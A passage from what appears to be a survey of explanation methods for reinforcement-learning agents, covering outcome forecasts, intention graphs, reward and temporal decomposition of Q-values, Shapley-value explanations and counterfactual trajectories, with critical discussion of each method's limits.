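Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

After the robot's left turn, for example, the probability of arriving is 0.7 at the fifth step, 0.3 at the fourteenth and zero at every other step. The expected reward is −1 for each of the first five steps and −0.3 for each of the next nine, which again adds up to −7.7.

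One could estimate these probabilities by counting how often the event occurs when the agent takes the action and then follows its policy for h steps. But if the policy always turns left at the junction, its own trips provide no data on turning right. Ruggeri and colleagues want forecasts for rejected actions too, so they need to learn from off-policy data, which is gathered by another, more exploratory policy.

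They do it by learning running totals. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the expected total of the outcome over the first h steps. After each observed step, the explainer makes the update

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α [o + γ Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a)]

with Q₀ = 0. The action a′ is the one the policy under explanation would take in s′, regardless of what the exploring agent does there. Because the update uses only one observed step at a time, it doesn't matter that the exploring agent soon wanders off. The difference between two successive totals then gives the forecast for a single step. If the taxi refuels 0.3 times on average in its first five steps and 0.5 times in its first six, the probability that it refuels at the sixth is 0.2 (with γ = 1).

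Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge to the right values if the explainer uses tables, every action keeps recurring in every state, and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace. They kept α at 0.1 in their experiment, so the proof doesn't cover it.

That experiment made the taxi task harder by adding fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel, but with probability 0.1 the taxi gets stuck in traffic and uses the fuel without moving. Running out of fuel ends the trip with a penalty of 100, compared with rewards of 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for the drop-off. Even a trip of eight moves has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of meeting no traffic, so any single predicted course will usually be wrong.

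The forecasts differ considerably for two starting positions that are identical except for one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10, without refueling. With 9 units, it will probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. A user can see from this roughly where the policy's threshold for refueling lies.

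The forecast for 10 units also includes some probability of refueling, because the policy sends the taxi to the gas station instead of continuing the direct trip if it gets stuck early on. A stated plan to fetch the passenger and drive straight to the destination would fail in that case, but the forecast allows for the change, as a contingent plan would. Unlike a contingent plan, though, the forecast doesn't state the condition, "if I get stuck early, I will refuel". It gives only the probability of refueling at each step, so the user has to guess that traffic is the cause, and that refueling at step 6 and finishing at step 9 belong to different trips.

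Such probabilities can also show a risk that the most likely sequence of events leaves out. In another state, the taxi most likely picks up the passenger at step 2 and finishes at step 7, but it also has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6.

Ruggeri and colleagues checked the forecasts against the exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the simulated world was small and had known rules. They did this for every state that the taxi met in 10,000 trips. Ordinary movement had the largest average error, with a mean squared error that corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The largest errors were much bigger, ranging from 0.12 for drop-offs to 0.28 for traffic and for movement when the policy chose the action. For actions it didn't choose, they reached 0.44 for drop-offs and 0.78 for movement.

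Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that their explanations are reliable. That holds on average, but the average covers 30 steps, and at many of them an event is almost impossible, so a forecast near zero is bound to be close. The forecast for a single action may be off by 0.28, or by far more if the taxi rejected that action. The explainers mostly underestimate probabilities, because all totals start at zero and each builds on the one before. The missing probability goes into a category that Ruggeri and colleagues label "terminated/unknown".

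Unlike a belief map, these explainers forecast what the policy leads to in the environment. Ruggeri and colleagues trained them after the policy was finished, on 5 million steps of fresh experience, ten times as many as they used to train the policy. For the badly trained blackjack agent, an explainer trained on that much good data would give the true odds of reaching 20 but would not reveal the mistake that made the agent take a card.

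### Inferring intentions from behavior alone

Sometimes an observer has only recordings of what the agent did, with no access to its policy or training. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses such recordings to build a graph of situations connected by probabilities. The observer describes each situation in a few simple terms, such as what the agent is holding, and counts how often each action and each new situation follows.

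The observer then proposes desires that the agent might have. Each desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfill it there, such as handing over soup at the serving counter. The agent's "intention" in a situation is the probability, according to the graph, that it will eventually fulfill the desire. Only probabilities above a threshold, such as 0.5, count as intentions. The method explains how the agent plans to fulfill the desire by tracing a path that moves at each step to the situation with the highest such probability. It explains why the agent took an action by checking whether the action raises that probability.

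Such an intention is a forecast, and it can differ from the agent's reason for acting. For example, the robot still goes left to get through the door although the door is now open only 40% of the time. Its chance of getting through is below 0.5, so the method wouldn't attribute to it the intention of getting through, even though that is why it turned left.

An agent with no aim can also seem likely to fulfill an intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. In one kitchen, they could attribute an intention to a trained agent 77% of the time, and the probability that it would fulfill that intention was 91%. An agent that moved at random also scored high on fulfillment in rare situations, because the kitchen's layout meant that almost any sequence of moves would eventually fulfill the intention.

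Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They could attribute an intention 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% probability that it would be fulfilled. The most common intention was to keep to the lane. The 92.0% figure comes from the same graph that assigns the intentions, so it isn't a test on new drives. It also leaves out every case where the probability was below the 50% threshold.

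In one recorded scene, much like Montese's example of a lane change interrupted by another car, the car was almost at a standstill. The method attributed to it an intention to move to the right, with a probability of 0.589, and a plan to accelerate while turning right. The car braked instead. The method's only explanation for the braking was a 20% chance of a tiny gain toward a lane change to the left. Montese and colleagues think the car was probably avoiding a collision, an aim they hadn't included in their list of desires.

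In a second discrepancy from the same scene, the car began its first lane change well before the method detected any intention to change lanes. Montese and colleagues traced the late detection to a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road but is missing from the dataset's map.

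## What do value-based explanations show, and what do they leave out?

The delivery robot could explain its left turn by the numbers it compared, 7.7 steps on average for left and 10 for right, instead of forecasting a course of events. If the robot always picks the action with the higher Q-value, this explanation must be faithful. But a user can't tell from two totals what the robot expects to gain, when it expects to gain it, or whether the totals match what it will do.

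### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Many agents collect several kinds of reward at once. For an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, for example, the reward is a sum of more than ten kinds, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the Q-value in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

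The sum runs over the kinds of reward c, and Q_c counts only future rewards of that kind.

If the robot receives a penalty of 4 each time it uses the door, going left is worth −7.7 for steps and −2.8 for penalties, while going right is worth −10 and 0. The robot then goes right because that is 2.3 worse on steps but 2.8 better on penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this comparison a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart, a format that researchers have also tested with lay users.

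A chart with a dozen bars is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It lists one action's advantages over another from the largest down, stopping once their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Suppose action A beats action B by 5, 3 and 1 on three kinds of reward and loses by 4 on another. The 5 alone exceeds the 4, so the explanation leaves out the 3 and the 1.

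The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make all the chosen advantages necessary. These are the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the chosen advantages with the smallest left out. In the example, the 5 is the only chosen advantage, so leaving it out gives a sum of 0, and the single disadvantage of 4 exceeds that. If A also lost by 2 on a fifth kind of reward, the disadvantages would total 6, and the explanation would need both the 5 and the 3. Leaving out the 3 would give a sum of 5, so the explanation would list both disadvantages, because neither exceeds 5 alone.

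"Sufficient" here refers only to the arithmetic. If the designers had never rewarded the things behind the 3 and the 1, the agent might have learned a different policy. The 5 would then change as well, and the agent might not choose A.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The task includes shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Just above the ground, the minimal explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, not the penalty for crashing, which one would expect to matter most there. The same was generally true at other moments. The agent landed safely, but it chose its actions almost entirely for rewards that its designers had meant only to guide its learning.

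### Changes of plan disappear into the average

The policy includes what to do when something goes wrong, so the robot's value of 7.7 steps already accounts for turning back at a shut door. That value remains correct on trips where the plan "I will go through the door" fails.

However, no single trip takes 7.7 steps, and a colleague who hears only that figure won't know that the robot might turn back.

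Splitting the value by kind of reward helps only if the designers chose suitable kinds. For example, they could have counted steps wasted on a shut door separately. The robot wastes 4 steps on 30% of its trips, so going left would be worth −1.2 for wasted steps and −6.5 for all others. A user would then see that the value includes some wasted steps, but not how often the robot wastes them.

The average covers only the changes of course that the present policy would make, not those that follow from retraining or a new destination.

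### Values for a policy the agent doesn't follow

In a standard textbook example, an agent has to cross a grid along the top of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping over the edge gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. While learning, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%, to keep trying alternatives.

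Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. Its update uses the maximum value over the next actions, as if the agent will never act at random again. But the agent still acts at random sometimes, and one random move in four takes it over the edge, so each square along the edge carries a 2.5% risk of falling, or about 22% over ten squares. If the agent explains its path by its Q-values, the explanation is faithful, because the agent did compare those values. The values would also be correct for an agent that had stopped exploring. But they are far too optimistic as a forecast of this agent's next crossing, because they don't include any falls.

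A related method called Sarsa updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Its values include the falls, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward than Q-learning during training. But designers typically switch off the random moves after training, and Sarsa's values then include falls that will no longer happen.

Juozapaitis and colleagues raise this objection to explanations based on a version of Sarsa, although the values Sarsa learned in their own small grid world were almost exactly right. They add that less exploration wouldn't solve the problem, because comparing two actions requires accurate values for the rejected one, and the agent can only learn those by trying it.

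Some ways of splitting rewards produce values that don't belong to any policy. An earlier method, HRA, learns each part of the Q-value separately, as if the agent will pursue only that kind of reward from the next step on. In the grid world of Juozapaitis and colleagues, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until its time ran out. The parts of its Q-values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode and any chance of further reward. After walking into the wall, the agent could still go for the treasure or for some gold, and HRA added up the values of both. The agent faced the same choice at the next step, so it walked into the wall again. The expected gold faithfully explains this behavior even though the agent never collected it.

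Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by updating all parts for the same next action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a\*) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward of kind c just received, and a\* is the action with the highest *total* value in the new state s′. The update for belief maps has the same form but uses visits instead of rewards. When the values are stored in tables and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, every part provably converges to its correct value for the best policy.

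### Why learned values tend to be too high

Q-learning also tends to overestimate the values of the policy it is learning about. Suppose three corridors each take 10 steps, but the robot's still-rough estimates are −9, −10 and −11. These are right on average, but Q-learning updates the preceding state using only the highest one, so the route through the corridors looks one step shorter than it is.

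Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that errors of any origin can have this effect. Suppose m actions have the same true value, and their estimates are right on average, with a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1)).

For the three corridors, C is 2/3, so the minimum is 0.58, and the actual error is 1.

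If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would make the same choices, and the difference between two actions' values would still be correct. In practice, the errors vary between states and actions, and they spread as the agent updates one estimate from another. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, which uses Q-learning to train a neural network, on Atari video games. In the six games they show in detail, its estimates were consistently higher than the rewards the trained agent then collected. In two of those games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores dropped when they began.

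Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to pick the best next action and another to evaluate it, so a chance overestimate in one set has less effect. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network as the second set, and the two tend to make similar errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates instead, which reduced the overestimation in 42 games, but the values were often too low when the two networks were entirely separate. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that values that are too low may also cause learning to settle on a solution that isn't the best.

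These tests provide little evidence about the value estimates for actions an agent rejects. Nagarajan and colleagues compared each estimate with the rewards that followed, which is possible only for actions the agent took. An explanation that compares two actions also depends on the estimate for the rejected one, which could be much less accurate.

Splitting the value can make some errors easier to notice. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent trained with HRA had large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. They traced the error to the program that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. A developer looking only at the total would probably have missed the error.

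### Splitting a value over time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when the agent expects each reward. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has a Q-value of 3.52. These totals are similar, but the rewards behind them arrive at different times:

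| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Without discounting, both routes would be worth 4. The drone goes down only because it gets the coins sooner than it would get the treasure. Splitting the value by kind of reward would show a treasure on one route and coins on the other, but not the difference in timing.

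In Temporal Reward Decomposition, the agent's network outputs a list for each action, containing the next N expected rewards, discounted, and a final entry for all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent uses these lists to choose its actions, taking the one with the highest total, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues calculate expected future outcomes with a separate model that they train afterwards.

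The network learns each entry separately. After a step from s to s′, the target for the first entry is the reward the agent has just received. The second reward after s is the first reward after s′, so the target for the second entry is the first entry of the list for the best action in s′, multiplied by γ. The later targets follow the same pattern, except that the last one combines the list's two final entries. The loss that training tries to minimize is the average squared difference between the entries and their targets. Towers and colleagues also tried a loss that compared only the totals, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the network didn't learn the correct entries, since a network can get the total right while putting the rewards at the wrong times.

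Towers and colleagues used this method to retrain existing DQN agents on three Atari games. The new agent first learned from the old agent's stored experience and then from 4 million steps of its own play. An extra term in the loss kept its choices close to the old agent's. With N = 25, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
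| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN agent. The scores come from one training run per game, and the new agents had extra training, so the results suggest that adding the lists does little harm, but not that it improves play. A retrained agent also differs from the original, so its lists can faithfully explain its own choices but only approximately explain the original agent's.

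Towers and colleagues used N = 40 for the explanations. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent was confident of rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead. It expected a third reward after 23 or 24 steps and a fourth after 30 to 40. They could read the expected rewards as probabilities because DQN training counts every positive reward as 1. When rewards vary in size, an expected reward of 2 might mean a certain reward of 2 or a 20% chance of 10.

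In another game, Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward slightly sooner, and after that the expected rewards were the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably do so a moment later. The Q-value of a rejected action is always based on the agent returning to its usual policy on the next step. The comparison therefore shows how much expected reward the agent loses by waiting one step, but not what would happen if it held its fire for longer.

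An explainer can also split a value by both kind of reward and time. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that does this to answer users' questions about an agent. A language model reads the reward code, identifies the reward's components and rewrites the code to report each one separately.

### Does explaining a value explain the action?

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between explaining an agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior, and predictions of those outcomes. For each, their framework, SVERL, uses Shapley values from game theory to calculate how much each feature of the present state contributes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

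In one example, a car reaches a junction where a sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Suppose the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Without the arrow, it would turn right half the time, so the arrow adds 0.5 to the probability of turning right and the distance adds nothing. But the route to the left is equally long, so neither feature affects the outcome.

The distance can help predict the outcome even though the car never uses it. The car's expected return is 8 from this junction and 9 from the next one, which is 2 miles from the destination. An observer who doesn't know which of the two junctions the car has reached would predict 8.5. Either the arrow or the distance alone would identify the junction, so each gets half of the change from 8.5 to 8, which is −0.25.

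Under this scheme, explaining a Q-value means explaining a prediction. Beechey and colleagues warn against treating such an explanation as an account of behavior, and give an example from tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has a value of 0 and no square contributes to that prediction. But the agent still has to block when the opponent is about to complete a line. Explaining the outcome instead assigns the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because the agent might fail to block if it couldn't see them.

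This warning applies to the value of a position, or of a single action, more than to a comparison between actions. In the tic-tac-toe position, blocking leads to a draw and any other move leads to a loss. If the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, that difference is why it blocks. Comparing the values of actions can therefore explain behavior if the agent uses them to choose.

Calculating exact Shapley values soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues reached that limit with Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, where the 16 squares give 65,536 combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes learning approximate values instead, which can be done with off-policy data.

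Agents trained by policy-based methods may choose actions without comparing values. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates values that help train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies reward decomposition to such agents to help designers find out why training goes wrong. The critic's values are useful for this because they affect what the actor learns, even though the actor can choose an action without using them.

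A similar gap can appear in agents built on language models. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested such agents as they moved through a partly hidden map or clicked through web pages. It used a probe, a simple model trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to estimate how good each available move or click was. To find the value of a click, the researchers had the agent continue from it 40 times. The probe could recover information about these values, but the values didn't determine what the agent did.

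## What does it mean to show what would have happened otherwise?

A user who asks why the delivery robot didn't go right may want to see the trip it would have made. The values −7.7 and −10 give only the average result of each choice. A simulation can produce the trip itself, but someone first has to decide what "going right" means. The robot could take one step to the right and then follow its policy. It could follow the right-hand route to the end because the user insists on it. It could follow a different policy that favors right turns. Or the building could be different, so that the robot's existing policy would have taken it right.

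These can lead to quite different trips. So far the robot has always carried on after turning right, but suppose it can also turn around in the right-hand corridor. After one step, carrying on would take 9 more steps, while going back and taking the left-hand route takes only 1 + 7.7 = 8.7 on average, so the robot turns around. One step to the right followed by the usual policy then takes 9.7 steps on average. The user sees the robot step right and come back, and learns nothing about the right-hand route, which takes 10 steps.

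### One changed action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that changes a single action and shows what follows beside what the agent would have done. COViz runs the agent in a simulator. At each state it saves the simulation, forces an alternative action and lets the agent's policy choose every action after that. After k steps it restores the saved state, and the agent continues with the action it preferred. By default the alternative is the agent's second choice, though a designer could use the worst action or one the user picks.

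Amitai and colleagues tried this on a simulated car on a highway, with k = 7. A red rectangle starts around the car and moves away from it as the two courses diverge. A smaller k may not leave enough time for the action's consequences to appear, while a larger one lets later events influence the result more than the action does.

An agent passes through too many states for a user to look at them all, so COViz can also select the most important ones. It scores a state by

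importance = |V(end of actual course) − V(end of alternative)|

where V is the value the agent assigns to the state it has reached after k steps. Amitai and colleagues interpret this as the estimated loss from choosing the alternative, but the score ignores which course is better. Take the robot with k = 7, in the original building where it can't turn around on the right. If the door is open, the robot has already arrived on the left and would have 3 steps to go on the right, so the score is 3. If the door is shut, it has 7 steps to go against 3, so the score is 4. COViz would therefore rank the trip on which the robot did worse above the one on which it did better. The score also leaves out the rewards collected on the way. Over the whole trip, the left turn saves 5 steps when the door is open and loses 4 when it is shut.

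Amitai and colleagues accept that seeing two outcomes doesn't directly explain why the agent acted. The user has to infer the agent's preferences, so the researchers also combine the display with reward decomposition.

### A course the user proposes

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), the user can propose one action or a whole sequence. The agent has to carry it out in a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and then its policy chooses the remaining actions. If the user specifies all ten steps of the right-hand route, the robot can't turn around after the first.

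The explanation then describes how the two courses differ, using models called influence predictors. Each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, has its own predictor, which learns from the agent's experience during training:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c. The program averages each predictor's values along each course and mentions the sources whose averages differ, in sentences such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs". For more complex tasks, it compares only the stretch around the disputed action and the five steps after it.

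That sentence suggests more than the predictor measures. Because of the absolute value, a penalty counts as a reward, and because of the maximum, the influence is calculated as if the agent will head straight for it. If falling down the stairs carries a penalty of 10 and γ is 0.9, the influence is 10 on the square next to the stairs and 9 on the one before it. These numbers are the same for an agent that might slip and for one that never could, although only the first has a reason to keep its distance. The agent also doesn't use the predictors to choose actions, so a user can learn from them that a route passes close to the stairs, but not that the agent avoided the route for that reason.

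Van der Waa and colleagues don't force the user's actions. In their example, a user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. They turn the question into a second set of values Q_I, which favors the actions the user asked about, and add it to the agent's own:

Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Applying the agent's usual rule for picking actions to Q_f gives the foil policy. The added values shrink with the distance d from the present state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), so the agent gradually returns to its own preferences. In the building where the robot can turn around, it would take the right-hand route if the added value were more than 2 for going right at the junction and more than 0.3 for carrying on one step later. After that, the robot prefers this route anyway.

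Van der Waa and colleagues choose this approach because it lets the agent depart from the request when doing so increases long-term reward, and because the result still reflects how the agent selects actions. However, their formula bases the extra reward on the difference in *immediate* reward between the two actions. For the robot, this difference is zero because every step carries the same penalty of 1, so the foil policy would be identical to the original. For the formula to work here, the extra reward would have to make up the difference in Q-values.

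The explanation then lists the consequences that occur in only one of the two courses. If it compares the most likely course under each policy, it again leaves out the shut door.

### A world in which the agent would have agreed

Counterfactual explanations of ordinary classifiers usually show how a different input would have changed the output. For example, a bank customer might learn how much less debt would have secured a loan. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this definition doesn't carry over directly to agents, which take sequences of actions and have goals and plans. An agent might have acted differently if its situation had been different, or if it had been pursuing another goal.

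For the robot, a different situation could be a door that is open less often. The explanation "I would have gone right if the door were open less than 4/9 of the time" gives the condition under which the robot's choice changes, not what happens on the right-hand route. It therefore comes closer to the robot's reasons than a description of another trip does, if the robot really would change its choice under that condition.

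In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They also train a reverse world model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. When a user proposes a different action, the forward model predicts where it would lead, and the reverse model then generates a picture of a state from which the agent might have got there by that action.

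Suppose that during training the robot went right only when the hall light was off, and that it can't see the hall from the right-hand corridor. The forward model predicts the corridor, and the reverse model generates a junction with the light off, because the light was usually off before the robot entered that corridor. The user learns that the light affects which way the robot goes and can try switching it off.

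The reverse model learns which states came before an action, and these can differ from the states that would make the agent choose it. If the robot sometimes went right at random while exploring, the model may generate a junction where the trained robot would still go left. Feeding the generated state back into the policy would reveal the mistake.

### The same chance events or new ones?

Even after we settle what "going right" means, what would have happened still depends on chance. On a day when the door is shut, going right would have taken the robot 10 steps instead of 14, although left was the better choice beforehand. A simulation has to replay the chance events that actually occurred to find how many steps the robot would have saved that day. Showing that left was the better choice requires running the simulation many times with new chance events, with the door open 70% of the time.

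Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, describe the difference with a structural causal model, which separates chance from everything else:

next state = f(state, action, u)

Here u stands for all the chance events at that step, and f is deterministic. To replay a step, one infers u from what happened, changes the action and applies f again with the same u. In the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. If the dinosaur stood still and one wants to know what a jump would have done, a replay keeps the same cacti and birds, while an ordinary simulation generates new ones.

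Replaying makes it easier to see what an action contributes. Suppose the robot can take a detour to the door that adds exactly one step to every trip. If we compare both routes on the same day, the detour always takes one step longer. If we compare them on separate days, the detour looks 8 steps shorter in 21% of comparisons, because the door was open for the detour and shut for the direct route. In another 21%, the reverse happens and the detour looks 10 steps longer.

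Kim and colleagues use this to train agents to play the dinosaur game. Agents that learned by comparing actions against the same obstacles later hit 3.3% of obstacles on average over 15 training runs. Agents that learned from newly drawn obstacles hit 7.3%, though their results varied widely between runs. A user who watches two simulated courses also has to tell an action's effect from luck, although the experiment didn't involve explanations.

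So replaying is a good way to work out what would have happened that day, but averaging over new draws is better for judging whether the agent chose well.

### Improving on a recorded course

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, replay chance to explain why a whole sequence of actions turned out as it did. They look for the alternative sequence that would have given the best result while differing from the recorded one in at most k actions. Working back from the last step, they calculate h(s, r, c), the best expected total reward from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. It is the larger of

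- R(s, recorded action) + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c)
- the highest value, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

The expectations weight each next state s′ by its probability *given what was observed at that step*. The result is a counterfactual policy, because the best changes may depend on how the alternative course unfolds.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients who had received up to 20 weekly sessions of therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were the themes therapists chose for each session. With up to three changes, the expected improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for a fifth. For one patient it was 9.5%, mainly from replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on activities when the symptoms began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had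 worked on the original trial found this sensible. The calculation may explain the patient's course, but not why the therapist chose those themes.

Limiting the number of changes keeps the alternative close to the record, but it can force pointless actions. In the record, the robot finds the door shut and turns back as its third action. If only the first action may change, the robot goes right, takes one more step and then turns back in an empty corridor, because its later actions must match the record. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, that repeating a recorded action may not be sensible once the alternative course has reached a different state.

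### When the record fits more than one causal model

Replaying chance also requires knowing how the chance events that affect one action's outcome relate to those that affect another's. Suppose the building has two side doors, each open on half of all days, and the robot can try only one a day. Today the first was shut. If the caretaker locks exactly one door each day, the second was open. If he locks both or neither, it was shut. If he decides about each door separately, there is a 50% chance it was open. The robot can't learn from its records which case holds, however many trips it makes, because it never tries both doors on the same day.

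Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore assume a particular kind of causal model, the Gumbel-Max model. Each possible next state s′ gets a random number U(s′), and the one with the largest value of

log P(s′ | s, a) + U(s′)

occurs. After observing a step, they sample sets of random numbers that would have produced it and use them again with a different action. The model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome stays the same unless the new action makes some other outcome *relatively* more likely than before.

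With the two doors, the model's result depends on how the designer describes the states. If the next state is only "through" or "blocked", both doors have the same probabilities, and the model implies that the second door was shut too. If the state includes which door the robot is at, the second door has its own random numbers, so its chance of being open is still 50%.

Kazemi and colleagues prove the general rule behind the second case. If two actions have no possible next state in common, the Gumbel-Max counterfactual is the same as an ordinary forecast. This becomes more likely as the alternative diverges from the recorded course. An explanation may then seem to describe what would have happened to this patient on those days, but it gives the average for any patient in that state. They restrict the alternatives to courses that the record still influences, which may exclude the best ones.

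Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual outcome across all models that fit, instead of choosing one model. Without further assumptions the range is often 0 to 1, as it is for the second door, so they require counterfactual stability and add a condition of their own. Under their condition, observing an outcome must not make it less likely in the counterfactual, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must not become more likely.

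*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data, and looks for the fewest changes that would have reached a target in the worst case. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated this number. In Frozen Lake, a small navigation task, the policies chosen with it had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for those from the cautious method. The number of changes needed also depends on the target. In one grid world where the agent had ended up in a fire, a single change avoided the fire on most paths but never led to the goal, whereas two changes led to the goal on over 60% of paths.

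### Better results from a second try

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend the search for small changes to actions that vary in degree, such as doses of insulin. They measure the size of a change by adding up the relative differences between the old and new actions:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. They then train a new policy to maximize total reward minus λD, where a larger λ penalizes changes more. The user can also fix some actions, for example by requiring 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL.

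This method doesn't need a causal model, because it draws new chance events for the alternative. But it compares the new results with the recorded one and counts the alternative as a success if any of several attempts does better. The robot could therefore pass this test by making the same choice again. If it turned left again in ten new attempts after a 14-step trip, it would almost certainly find the door open at least once.

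Dong and colleagues include a baseline that shows how much this matters. They reran the original trained policy from the same starting states. In Lunar Lander, this produced at least one better result for 61% of the recorded courses with a single environment and 50% with varied gravity, compared with 81% and 82% for their own method. Their method finds improvements that rerunning the old policy misses, but a better result alone isn't evidence that the recorded actions were at fault. Running the old and new actions against the same chance events, or averaging many runs of each, would give a fairer comparison.

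### When an alternative beats the agent's choice

Explanations often use alternatives to show that the agent chose well. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) do this for whole trajectories. They take a common measure of a state's importance, the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values, and multiply it by how close the agent is to its goal, as estimated from its value function. They average this score over each trajectory and, from the highest-ranking trajectories, pick the one with the best result. At each state along it, they force a different action and then let the agent's policy finish the trajectory. In some cases, these alternatives turned out better than the original.

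They tested both scores on Lunar Lander and on Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a given height. For the trajectory selected by the new score, every alternative had a lower reward in Lunar Lander and took longer in Acrobot. For the trajectory selected by the older score, several alternatives were better, so an explanation that presented that trajectory as the agent's best course would have been wrong.

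The older score measures how much is at stake, not how well the agent did. In Lunar Lander, its top five trajectories all reached the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. The new score's top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. Clifford and colleagues collected trajectories throughout training, so some came from versions of the agent that hadn't yet learned the task. If the alternatives follow a later policy, they may do better because of what the agent does after the changed action, even if that action was no improvement.

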